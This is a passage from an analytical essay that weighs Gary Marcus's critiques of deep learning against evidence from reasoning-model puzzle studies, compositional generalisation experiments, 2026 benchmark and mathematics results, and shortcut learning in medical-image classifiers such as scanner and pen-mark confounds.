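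One failure came on a question only slightly different from one the network could answer. The network had seen one colour word, say the word for red, in several combinations, but another, say the word for blue, only by itself. Translated into English, the question was "red surround blue after blue thrice", and the right answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network answered correctly for 46% of the colour pairings, or 70% if a second way of reading the question is allowed. Its success also varied with the colour, from 62% when the word seen only by itself meant green to 16% when it meant yellow. Showing the examples in a different order raised all these figures, which is also a sign of fragility, since neither the order nor the colour should matter.

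Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule for repeating a colour. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat twice" or "repeat eight times", though it did worse on the longer repetitions. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or a word that left the colour as it was. All the operations in its training had produced between two and eight colours. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without fourfold repetition, it could not reliably learn that either.

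The failure at nine fits Marcus's account of extrapolation. The failure at four is more worrying, because four lies between numbers the network had practised, and most people would call that interpolation. It suggests that a test case can appear to be well inside the training space and still be outside what the network has learned. The comparison with people calls for caution, because Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would handle these cases easily but did not test any, and because the network had only about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

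### Apple's puzzles

In 2025 the argument moved on to reasoning models, which are language models trained further, usually with rewards for correct answers, to write out long working before they answer. The Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased in steps.

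The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. Claude was almost perfect with five discs and nearly always failed with eight. All the reasoning models showed a similar collapse at some level of difficulty. As they approached that level, they also began to write less working, although most were far below their output limits. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made no real difference.

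Claude also failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11 moves. It could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 31, so the number of moves can't have been the only problem. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the river puzzle might be rarer on the web, so the models might have seen fewer examples of it. They could not check this because they didn't know what was in the training data.

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

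- Listing every move takes a lot of text. Even a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) right has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 of them without a mistake. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose.
- The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, yet the study had counted these cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models succeeded with 15 discs.

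The second objection was clearly right, and Apple's researchers removed those cases in a revised version, though they noted that models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. The first objection is weaker. Lawsen estimated that the output limits would allow 12 or 13 discs, but most models collapsed before nine. Apple's researchers added that in the eight-disc puzzle the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before models reached the output limit.

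A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the results well either. If a model had a 1 in 40 chance of error at each move, its first error would come at around move 40 on average, but it would complete the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle less than half the time. Claude almost always completed them. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that each move became harder to get right as the puzzle grew.

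In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, Gemini could get 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Worked solutions for 100 pairs are presumably rare online, so scarcity of examples can't be the whole explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how few valid solutions the smaller puzzles have.

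Whether the objection about programs matters depends on what the test is for. Apple's researchers banned tools because they wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves, and a standard program for the Tower of Hanoi was probably already in the training data. But in practice, users can usually let such a system write and run code, and will care more about the result than the steps. Lawsen also ran too few trials to give reliable success rates.

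In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said the Apple study confirmed the argument about training distributions that he had been making since 1998. He conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but replied that computers exist to do such tedious tasks reliably, and that errors are harder to excuse in a model with gigabytes of memory than in a person. He considered letting a model write code the best case, but still unreliable.

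The study supports Marcus less directly than he suggests. He notes himself that solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, so eight discs may not be outside the training distribution. The experiment shows that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure. Newer models complete much longer tasks, so the point of collapse should not be taken as a fixed limit.

### Chain of thought on unfamiliar tasks

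Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University avoided the problem of unknown training data by creating all of it themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they asked whether chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, helps it with tasks unlike those in training. Their main experiments used language models trained from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They also trained two existing models further, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but did not test the leading commercial systems.

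Zhao and colleagues trained models on two operations on strings of letters. One moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each task combined two operations, and the models had to write out the intermediate string as well as the answer. They got everything right on combinations from training. When they were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right.

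The models' written steps were often a poor guide to whether the final answer was correct. With the fourth combination, the steps were correct but the answer was almost always wrong. In another test, the models had practised the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the other. They repeated the steps they had practised, so the steps were always wrong, but the answer was always right because the order doesn't affect the result.

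Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or remove letters to produce four. But a model that had failed on a new combination learned it quickly with further training, even when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples were of that kind.

Zhao and colleagues back up their account with a theorem about the average error on new tasks:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

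R_train is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on any one example. Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Because it gives only an upper limit on the error, it can be reassuring when Δ is small, but it can't predict failure. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B and therefore uninformative. This includes tests on combinations that never occurred in training, for which Δ is 1. The evidence that models fail on such tasks comes entirely from the experiments.

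Those experiments are a hard test for narrowly trained models. When a model is trained on only three combinations of two operations, little in its training leads it to treat the operations as separate parts, and it can learn three procedures instead. Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on 100,000 languages, did learn to recombine words. Results from the narrowly trained models may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained on much of the web.

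### Which failures went away

Failure with a new word is the clearest example of a solved problem, and researchers solved it by changing the training. These controlled studies provide less evidence that size alone helps. Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern of failure in their smallest and largest models. Larger commercial models usually have more varied training data as well, so when they do better, it is hard to tell how much is due to size and how much to the data.

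Failure on longer tasks has been more persistent. Recurrent networks failed on them in 2017, meta-learning did not solve the problem, and it recurred in the string tasks, where even shorter inputs caused trouble. The 2026 retest also showed that success on a few examples of a skill is weak evidence of success on the rest, because a network can answer one question and fail on a nearly identical one. In each case, the training data had covered one kind of variation well and another hardly at all.

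This supports Marcus's claim about training distributions better than his claim about compositional structure. Networks can learn to combine familiar parts if their training encourages it enough, but the ability may not extend to kinds of variation that were absent from training. The claim about training distributions is harder to test for large commercial models, since outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to compare how well models write programs in very obscure programming languages and in common ones.

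## Marcus's forecasts and the record of large models

Marcus has made public predictions about deep learning since November 2012, when he wrote about it in The New Yorker. He quoted the piece at length in the 2018 Nautilus essay and stood by it. He had written that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. It had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to perform logical inferences. He expected it to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling", and noted that the most powerful AI systems used it as one element in a complicated ensemble.

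Marcus later developed these points into four testable predictions: that making networks bigger would stop producing worthwhile gains, that deep learning would not achieve open-ended inference or common sense, that it would remain unreliable on cases unlike its training data, and that it would need symbolic components. Some have held up better than others, so a single verdict on his record would be misleading.

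### The replies of 2018

The 2018 paper drew replies within days. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, called it disappointing in his opening tweet and complained that it barely addressed successes such as translation. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* reproduced the tweet, and Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported the rest of his argument. Dietterich said that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates it in another language, and he said it did this better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He saw deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out.

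LeCun wrote that "Tom is exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled, and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, answered the charge of hype more generally in an interview with Martin Ford that appeared the same year. He said that people had expected great things of earlier AI and been let down, but deep learning had already done great things, so it could not all be hype. Marcus could have agreed, since he praised the same successes.

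LeCun's point about supervised learning has held up better than the tone in which he made it. Marcus had discussed learning without labels, including a method LeCun favoured, in which a network is trained on videos to predict the next frame. Marcus thought the method useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Developers train large language models in much the same way, using unlabelled text instead of video. Marcus had therefore considered the idea behind today's models but expected little from it on the problems where it has since made the most progress. Dietterich also chose a good example, because the transformer was first developed for translation.

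When Marcus and Dietterich argued again in December 2018, Marcus accepted that nobody had proved formal limits on deep learning and that the method was still evolving, but he pointed to strong evidence of limits in practice, such as poor reasoning and poor language comprehension. That was reasonable at the time, but much of this evidence is now out of date because networks have since improved.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

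In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He opened the paper with a remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that progress in vision and speech had entered diminishing returns. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in Nautilus, he extended the warning to language models. His target was the idea that companies could reach general intelligence by training ever larger networks on ever more data. Supporters of this idea relied on scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described in 2020. In its simplest form, a scaling law is

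L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the model's error in predicting the next word, C is the amount of computing used in training, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to past results. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing lowers the error by about 11%, and a further 11% takes ten times as much again. Returns therefore diminish even when the law holds perfectly, so evidence of diminishing returns is not evidence of a wall.

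Marcus pointed out that a scaling law is an observed trend that might not last, and that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them. He also cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Hinton disagreed, saying in VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution will continue* that progress would keep accelerating.

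In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed his essay and judged almost every statement in it still true or not yet settled. He conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped" and said he would soften the essay's title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. In the interview with Hoffmann, published in 2025, he said that the big companies were not getting the results they expected from their largest training runs.

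The results from 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that deep learning has hit a general wall. ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of reasoning tests that Chollet started, puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

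The result also bears on one of Marcus's arguments from 2022. He had emphasised a contest at NetHack, a dungeon game, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He suspected that deep learning lost because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't rely on memorised positions. ARC-AGI-3 also tests players on unfamiliar situations, and models went from almost nothing to most of the available marks in eight months. Some of that gain may have come from training on similar tasks after the launch, which would fit Marcus's view that networks do well close to their training data, but developers who can extend what models can do that quickly have not hit a wall.

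A narrower version of the forecast may still be right. Companies reached the current results by training larger networks on more text, but also by training them further as reasoning models and giving them tools. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these contributed, because the companies disclose so little about how they train their best models.

### Inference and common sense

In the 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that no deep-learning system could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy, which was true at the time. He went further, writing that problems of common sense lay essentially outside the scope of deep learning. His examples included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. In 2022 he added a failure by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released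 in 2020. He gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drank the mixture and died.

Today's models handle all of these easily. But published questions and their answers can end up in the training data, so old examples are weak evidence in either direction. Open problems in mathematics are better evidence because nobody had written down the answers.

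On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 such problems, all from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. The average result took about three hours of computing at the level an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expected that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

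Within weeks, AI had also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People can't yet read it in any useful sense. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026)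 reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

These results contradict Marcus's claim to Hoffmann that generative AI works for pattern recognition but not for formal reasoning, whether in chess or about the everyday world. Formal reasoning has since become one of the areas where AI is strongest. The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) conceded in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence. He wrote that it could also be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had said nothing about the system's design, training or failure rate.

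His complaint about secrecy was fair. The claim of "no generality whatsoever" is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, since those tasks are not mathematical proofs. But neither result shows that a model has everyday common sense. Since 2014, Marcus has proposed testing for that by having a system watch a film and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something or why a line is funny. In the 2025 interview, he thought AI still could not do this, and said he would be impressed by a system that could do it with new films not in its training data. Using such films makes this a better test than the carrot or cranberry juice examples.

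### The dispute over credit

Marcus argues that much of this progress came from the hybrids he had been recommending. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he reasons that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, that symbolic systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and that a system with both should make up for the weaknesses of each. The 2022 essay gave further reasons: much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, symbols are more reliable for arithmetic, and engineers can formally verify a symbolic program in ways that they can't verify a network.

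In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list systems that they think support this. They include code interpreters, which run programs that a language model has written, and two Google DeepMind systems for Olympiad mathematics. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a program that makes logical deductions, and AlphaProof appears to use a language model to steer a search through formal proofs in Lean. In the spring of 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus added the agent to his examples in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The leaked code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, largely nested if-then rules, which he described as straight out of classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling.

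Critics reply that Marcus has weakened his claim. They argue that he used to say networks could not reason, and now takes credit when a network writes and runs a program. They see a network that has learned when to call a tool, and what input to give it, as a success for deep learning.

The charge that Marcus changed his position is only partly fair. He recommended hybrids in 2018, and in 2022 he already counted AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, as a hybrid. But in 2018 he also proposed using deep learning for perceptual classification and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. In a programming agent, the neural network does most of the inference too. It interprets the request, identifies what is wrong with the program and generates the code, while the interpreter carries out the instructions.

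The bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what counts as neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus ask in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and they leave the question open. They also describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as very much in the spirit of neuro-symbolic modelling because its designers built in geometric constraints. Convolution is a geometric constraint too, so by that standard an ordinary X-ray classifier would be partly neuro-symbolic. If nested if-then rules are enough, every network in use qualifies because all of them run inside conventional software, and a prediction that deep learning will need symbols in that sense could not have been wrong.

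*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), by Nicola Jones in Scientific American, describes a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The vast majority of responding members said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary. But Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Jones that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was probably a mistake. He has long argued that methods which use more computing, through search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. LeCun has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

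Some experiments support a more modest claim, that adding symbolic programs to neural networks reduces the data and computing they need. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they relate, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Jones that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task and that hers needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many examples, her system still reaches 92%.

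In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a system with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. When they combined it with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either alone. This direct test of a hybrid supports Marcus's position. But combining two very different programs often helps, whether they are symbolic or neural, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that symbolic systems are cheap to run than that they are necessary.

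To win the argument, Marcus's side would have to say in advance which components count as symbolic, then show that removing only those components reduces performance much more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. Showing that tools help is not enough, since a calculator also helps people who can reason well. The other side would have to show a network doing equally well without an interpreter, a proof checker or a search program, both in training and in use. If developers reward a model whenever the proof checker Lean accepts its proof, the model has learned from a symbolic system, even if it later runs without one.

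The available evidence meets neither standard. Apple's puzzle study banned tools, but it tested models from early 2025. Only 42% of OpenAI's mathematical results came with a complete Lean proof, which suggests that the model can reason in ordinary mathematical language, but OpenAI has not said what part Lean played in training it. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by nearly 30 points because of the setup around the model. That gap would support Marcus's case if the adapted setup did some of the reasoning, but not if it only presented the task in a more convenient form.

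A hospital buying a system needs to know whether it works, but has little need to settle which research tradition deserves the credit.

### Capability and reliability

Marcus has been most consistent about reliability, and his record is better on this subject. In 2018 he called deep learning easily fooled. In 2022 he wrote that it was at its best when the stakes were low and rough results would do, and he named radiology and driverless cars as fields that call for much more caution. One of his examples was a Tesla that recognised neither a person in the middle of the road nor the stop sign they were holding, so the driver had to take over.

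Marcus (2026) still argues that language models are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he cites studies in which companies got little return from them, though he allows that reliability may be improving. Return on investment is a poor measure of reliability because it also depends on prices and on how a company organises its work. His more general claim, that generative AI will fail on cases "far enough" from its training examples, is also hard to test. Without a way to measure that distance, he can always say after a success that the case was not far enough away.

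The claim is more useful when separated from the question of how capable a system is. Capability is what a system can do, which an average score measures reasonably well, while reliability is whether a user can depend on the answer to the case at hand. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or roughly 9%. That is extraordinary capability, and the failures did little harm because mathematicians can set aside a proof that doesn't work. Lean can check a formal proof line by line, no matter how erratic the system that wrote it is. Even so, within the first few days Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

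No program can check the reading of a chest X-ray the way Lean checks a proof. A misreading may be revealed by a biopsy or by a cancer that appears a year later. If a classifier reads 98% of 10,000 scans correctly, it misreads 200, and the average doesn't show which ones. The errors might be scattered at random, or most of them might come from one old scanner or one group of patients.

A classifier's confidence can help radiologists find its errors, but only if it tends to be lower on the scans the classifier gets wrong. Suppose one system reports 98% confidence on every scan and is right 98% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the errors. A second system has the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but it reports 99.9% on 9,000 scans and 81% on the other 1,000. If it is also well calibrated, it makes about 9 errors in the first group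 and 190 in the second, so a radiologist who rereads only the 1,000 doubtful scans will recheck about 95% of its mistakes.

This only works while the confidence can be trusted. A developer checks calibration on a particular set of patients, and it may not hold for scans that look different, where a warning would be most valuable. Adding a symbolic component would not necessarily help, because a rule that sends every patient with a collapsed lung to the front of the queue still depends on a network to detect the collapsed lung. Belle and Marcus say that almost all statistical models struggle when conditions differ from those in their training data, so replacing the network with a simpler model would not remove the problem.

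## How the argument applies to reading scans

Marcus made his case about medicine in *Advancing AI in health care: It's all about trust*, an October 2019 essay for the health news site STAT. He wrote it with Max Little, who taught machine learning at the University of Birmingham. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Long-promised AI revolution’ in healthcare delayed by shortcomings* (2019) reprinted several of the essay's main passages.

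Marcus and Little began with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Three years later, they noted, hundreds of start-ups were applying deep learning to radiology, yet AI had replaced approximately zero radiologists. A fuller quotation in The New Republic shows that Hinton had added "It might be 10 years", which Marcus and Little left out. Hinton has since conceded that he was too quick and focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder. Still, job numbers are weak evidence about how well networks read scans, because employment also depends on regulation, legal liability and the demand for scans.

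Marcus and Little next criticized the laboratory evidence. They wrote that journals rarely publish studies in which machines do worse than doctors, and that the press covers such studies even less. Most published research also measured accuracy on benchmarks, with too little testing on data collected elsewhere under different conditions. In drug development, nobody treats success in a small Phase 1 trial as a guarantee of success in Phase 3, but Marcus and Little thought people were treating early AI results that way. These are good objections, but they would apply to any new diagnostic tool.

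The objection specific to deep learning is that a network finds associations but cannot distinguish causes from coincidences. Marcus and Little said a network might mistake an overturned school bus for a snowplow because of the surrounding snow. They also warned of deliberate tampering, as with the altered stop signs. Few people have a reason to tamper with a hospital's scans, however, so coincidental associations are probably the greater danger there.

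### The portable scanner

Marcus and Little imagined a hospital with two X-ray machines, one portable and one fixed. Staff use the portable machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so visual signs that a film came from that machine predict disease. The essay gave no figures, but suppose the hospital takes 500 films with each machine, and that 40% of the patients on the portable machine have the disease, compared with 5% on the fixed one.

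| Machine | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Fixed | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A network could ignore the lungs and label every portable film as diseased. It would flag 200 of the 225 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 89%, and clear 475 of the 775 healthy ones, a specificity of 61%. Because this rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or 0.75, counting ties as half. At a hospital that uses only portable machines, the same rule would flag every patient. They would all get the same score, so the AUC would be 0.5.

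An ordinary internal test would not reveal the problem. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 films at random, those films will have roughly the same mix of machines and the same disease rates, so the rule will again score about 0.75. Testing on more films from the same hospital would only measure that figure more precisely.

A network that uses the shortcut can even score higher on the internal test. Suppose that a real sign of the disease appears in the lungs of 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of which machine took the film. A network that uses only this sign has an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals. A network that ranks patients using both the sign and the machine has an AUC of 0.88 at the first hospital but only 0.80 at the all-portable one. A developer choosing between them on the internal test would pick the second network and overestimate how well it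 will do elsewhere. In practice, a network that uses both seems more likely than one that uses only the machine.

A tester who suspects that a model is relying on which machine took the X-ray can check using the hospital's own films, by scoring those from each machine separately. The rule "portable means diseased" has an AUC of 0.5 within each group. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) ran a more thorough test in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. Their classifiers identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, symptoms, scanner and other hospital details, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

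Badgeley and colleagues' fracture classifier was at a disadvantage because it relied on image features that a network had learned from everyday photographs. When they ran a similar test on another group's hip-fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details to match patients on in that test, but the result suggests that a network doesn't always depend on the shortcuts available to it.

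Shortcuts of this kind can be hard for people to notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to tell which department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had taken a portable chest X-ray (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018). It separated the inpatient wards from the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images themselves.

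Marcus and Little doubted that more data alone would solve such problems. In the portable-scanner example, they are right about data from the same hospital, because a million more films would teach the same rule. Films from hospitals that use their machines differently could weaken the link between machine and disease, but pooling hospitals can create a new shortcut. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the combined films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

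### Rulers and pen marks

The essay's other examples involved skin cancer. A dermatologist might measure only suspicious-looking moles with a ruler, so a ruler in a training image predicts cancer. Pen marks around a mole can mislead a network in the same way. Rulers and pen marks still appear in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images used to train networks, according to *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026).

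*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how purple surgical ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without the ink. The ink cut specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Despite the extra false alarms, the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the benign moles' scores but left most of them below those of the melanomas.

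In 2021 Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 moles. Four of the six designs cut a commercial network's specificity from 87.9% to somewhere between 0% and 43.9%, while the other two had no significant effect. Marcus and Little's warning about rulers was therefore correct for this system, but the size of the effect depended on the scale bar.

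They argued that a system needs at least to know what a pen mark looks like, and that it would help to know that skin does not develop violet stripes on its own. Cropping out the ink is a simpler remedy for some images, and in the 2019 study it raised specificity to 97.2%. Broader training does not automatically provide the understanding they wanted, either. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose image-and-text model. Adding purple dots to pictures of darker skin made the model more likely to call a lesion malignant. On lighter skin, the dots had this effect only when the prompt contained no worked examples. OpenFlamingo is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so those models may not have the same fault.

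### Patient history and human checks

Marcus and Little also argued that radiology involves more than interpreting images. Anand Prabhakar, an emergency radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told them that pneumonia on a chest X-ray can look the same as other conditions, including cancer. Radiologists choose between the possibilities using information such as fever, age, smoking history and blood test results.

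This limits any system that receives only the image, and developers can address it by supplying the missing facts. When Badgeley and colleagues added patient details such as age, pain and a recent fall, their AUC for hip fractures rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Adding hospital details, such as the scanner and the department, raised it to 0.91. However, more context can also give a network more shortcuts, so some of the gain from hospital details may disappear at a hospital that organises its work differently.

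The essay's advice was to use deep learning as a "closely monitored tool", with frequent human checks, and not to let it act alone. Shortcuts make those checks harder. In the portable-scanner example, a radiologist who knows that a patient was X-rayed in bed can already put the chance of disease at 40%. The network's flag is 2.3 times as common among diseased patients as among healthy ones. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise from 40:60 to about 92:60, a probability of roughly 60%. The true figure is still 40%, because the flag only reflects what the radiologist already knew. Badgeley and colleagues raised the same concern about doctors who don't know what a network's prediction is based on.

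### Compositional structure in a scan

Compositional structure matters for some kinds of image reading, though the essay says little about it. Suppose a radiologist writes, "New 8 mm nodule in the left lung. Small effusion on the right, unchanged. No pneumothorax." (An effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the same space.) Swapping "left" and "right" would keep the same words but put the nodule in the right lung and the effusion on the left.

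Marcus's 2018 objection to flat lists would apply here, because a list containing "nodule", "effusion", "left" and "right" doesn't record which finding is on which side.

The reader also has to attach size and number to the right finding, since two 4 mm nodules are not one 8 mm nodule. Negation has to apply to the right words. "No effusion or pneumothorax" rules out both conditions, while "no effusion, but a pneumothorax" rules out only one. To describe how a nodule has changed, the reader has to find it on two films and compare its sizes. This procedure is the same for any nodule of any size, which makes it a rule over variables, like the copying rule in Marcus's early experiments.

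If each of ten findings can be absent, on the left, on the right or on both sides, there are 4¹⁰ possible combinations, just over a million, without counting differences in size or change over time. The NIH collection contains 112,120 films, so it must leave out most of these combinations.

A network does not necessarily need training examples of every combination of findings. It could have 20 separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each finding on each side, which together could describe every combination. This works well as long as each finding looks much the same whatever else is present. It may fail when one finding changes the appearance of another, for example when a large effusion hides pneumonia behind it.

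How much Marcus's argument matters depends on the task. Saying whether a film shows pneumonia, or whether a mole is malignant, requires hardly any compositional structure in the answer. Deciding whether a nodule has grown requires more, and writing a full report requires much more. A network can therefore be excellent at yes-or-no questions even if Marcus is right about compositional structure.

Experiments on medical images have so far tested a different kind of combination. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) described each set of images by its scan type, body part and task, then trained a multimodal model on some combinations and tested it on others. In one case, the model's accuracy on X-rays of the head rose from 49% to 91% after training on X-rays of bones and CT scans of brains. Cai and colleagues counted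 37 of 43 such tests as successes, though many of the gains were only a few percentage points.

In *CrossMed*, Singh, Ujjain and colleagues (2025) found that two multimodal models averaged 83.2% accuracy when the training data shared two of these three elements with the test, but 48.7% when they shared at most one. Yet accuracy was higher, at 58.1%, when they shared none, so overlap cannot fully explain the results. Both studies suggest that models can reuse some of what they learn about scan types and body parts, but neither tests whether a model can report an unusual combination of findings in one patient.

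### Four predictions

Applied to medical imaging, Marcus's three claims lead to predictions that researchers can test.

| Claim | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation beyond the training distribution | Performance falls at new hospitals | Little or no fall at many hospitals with different scanners and patients |
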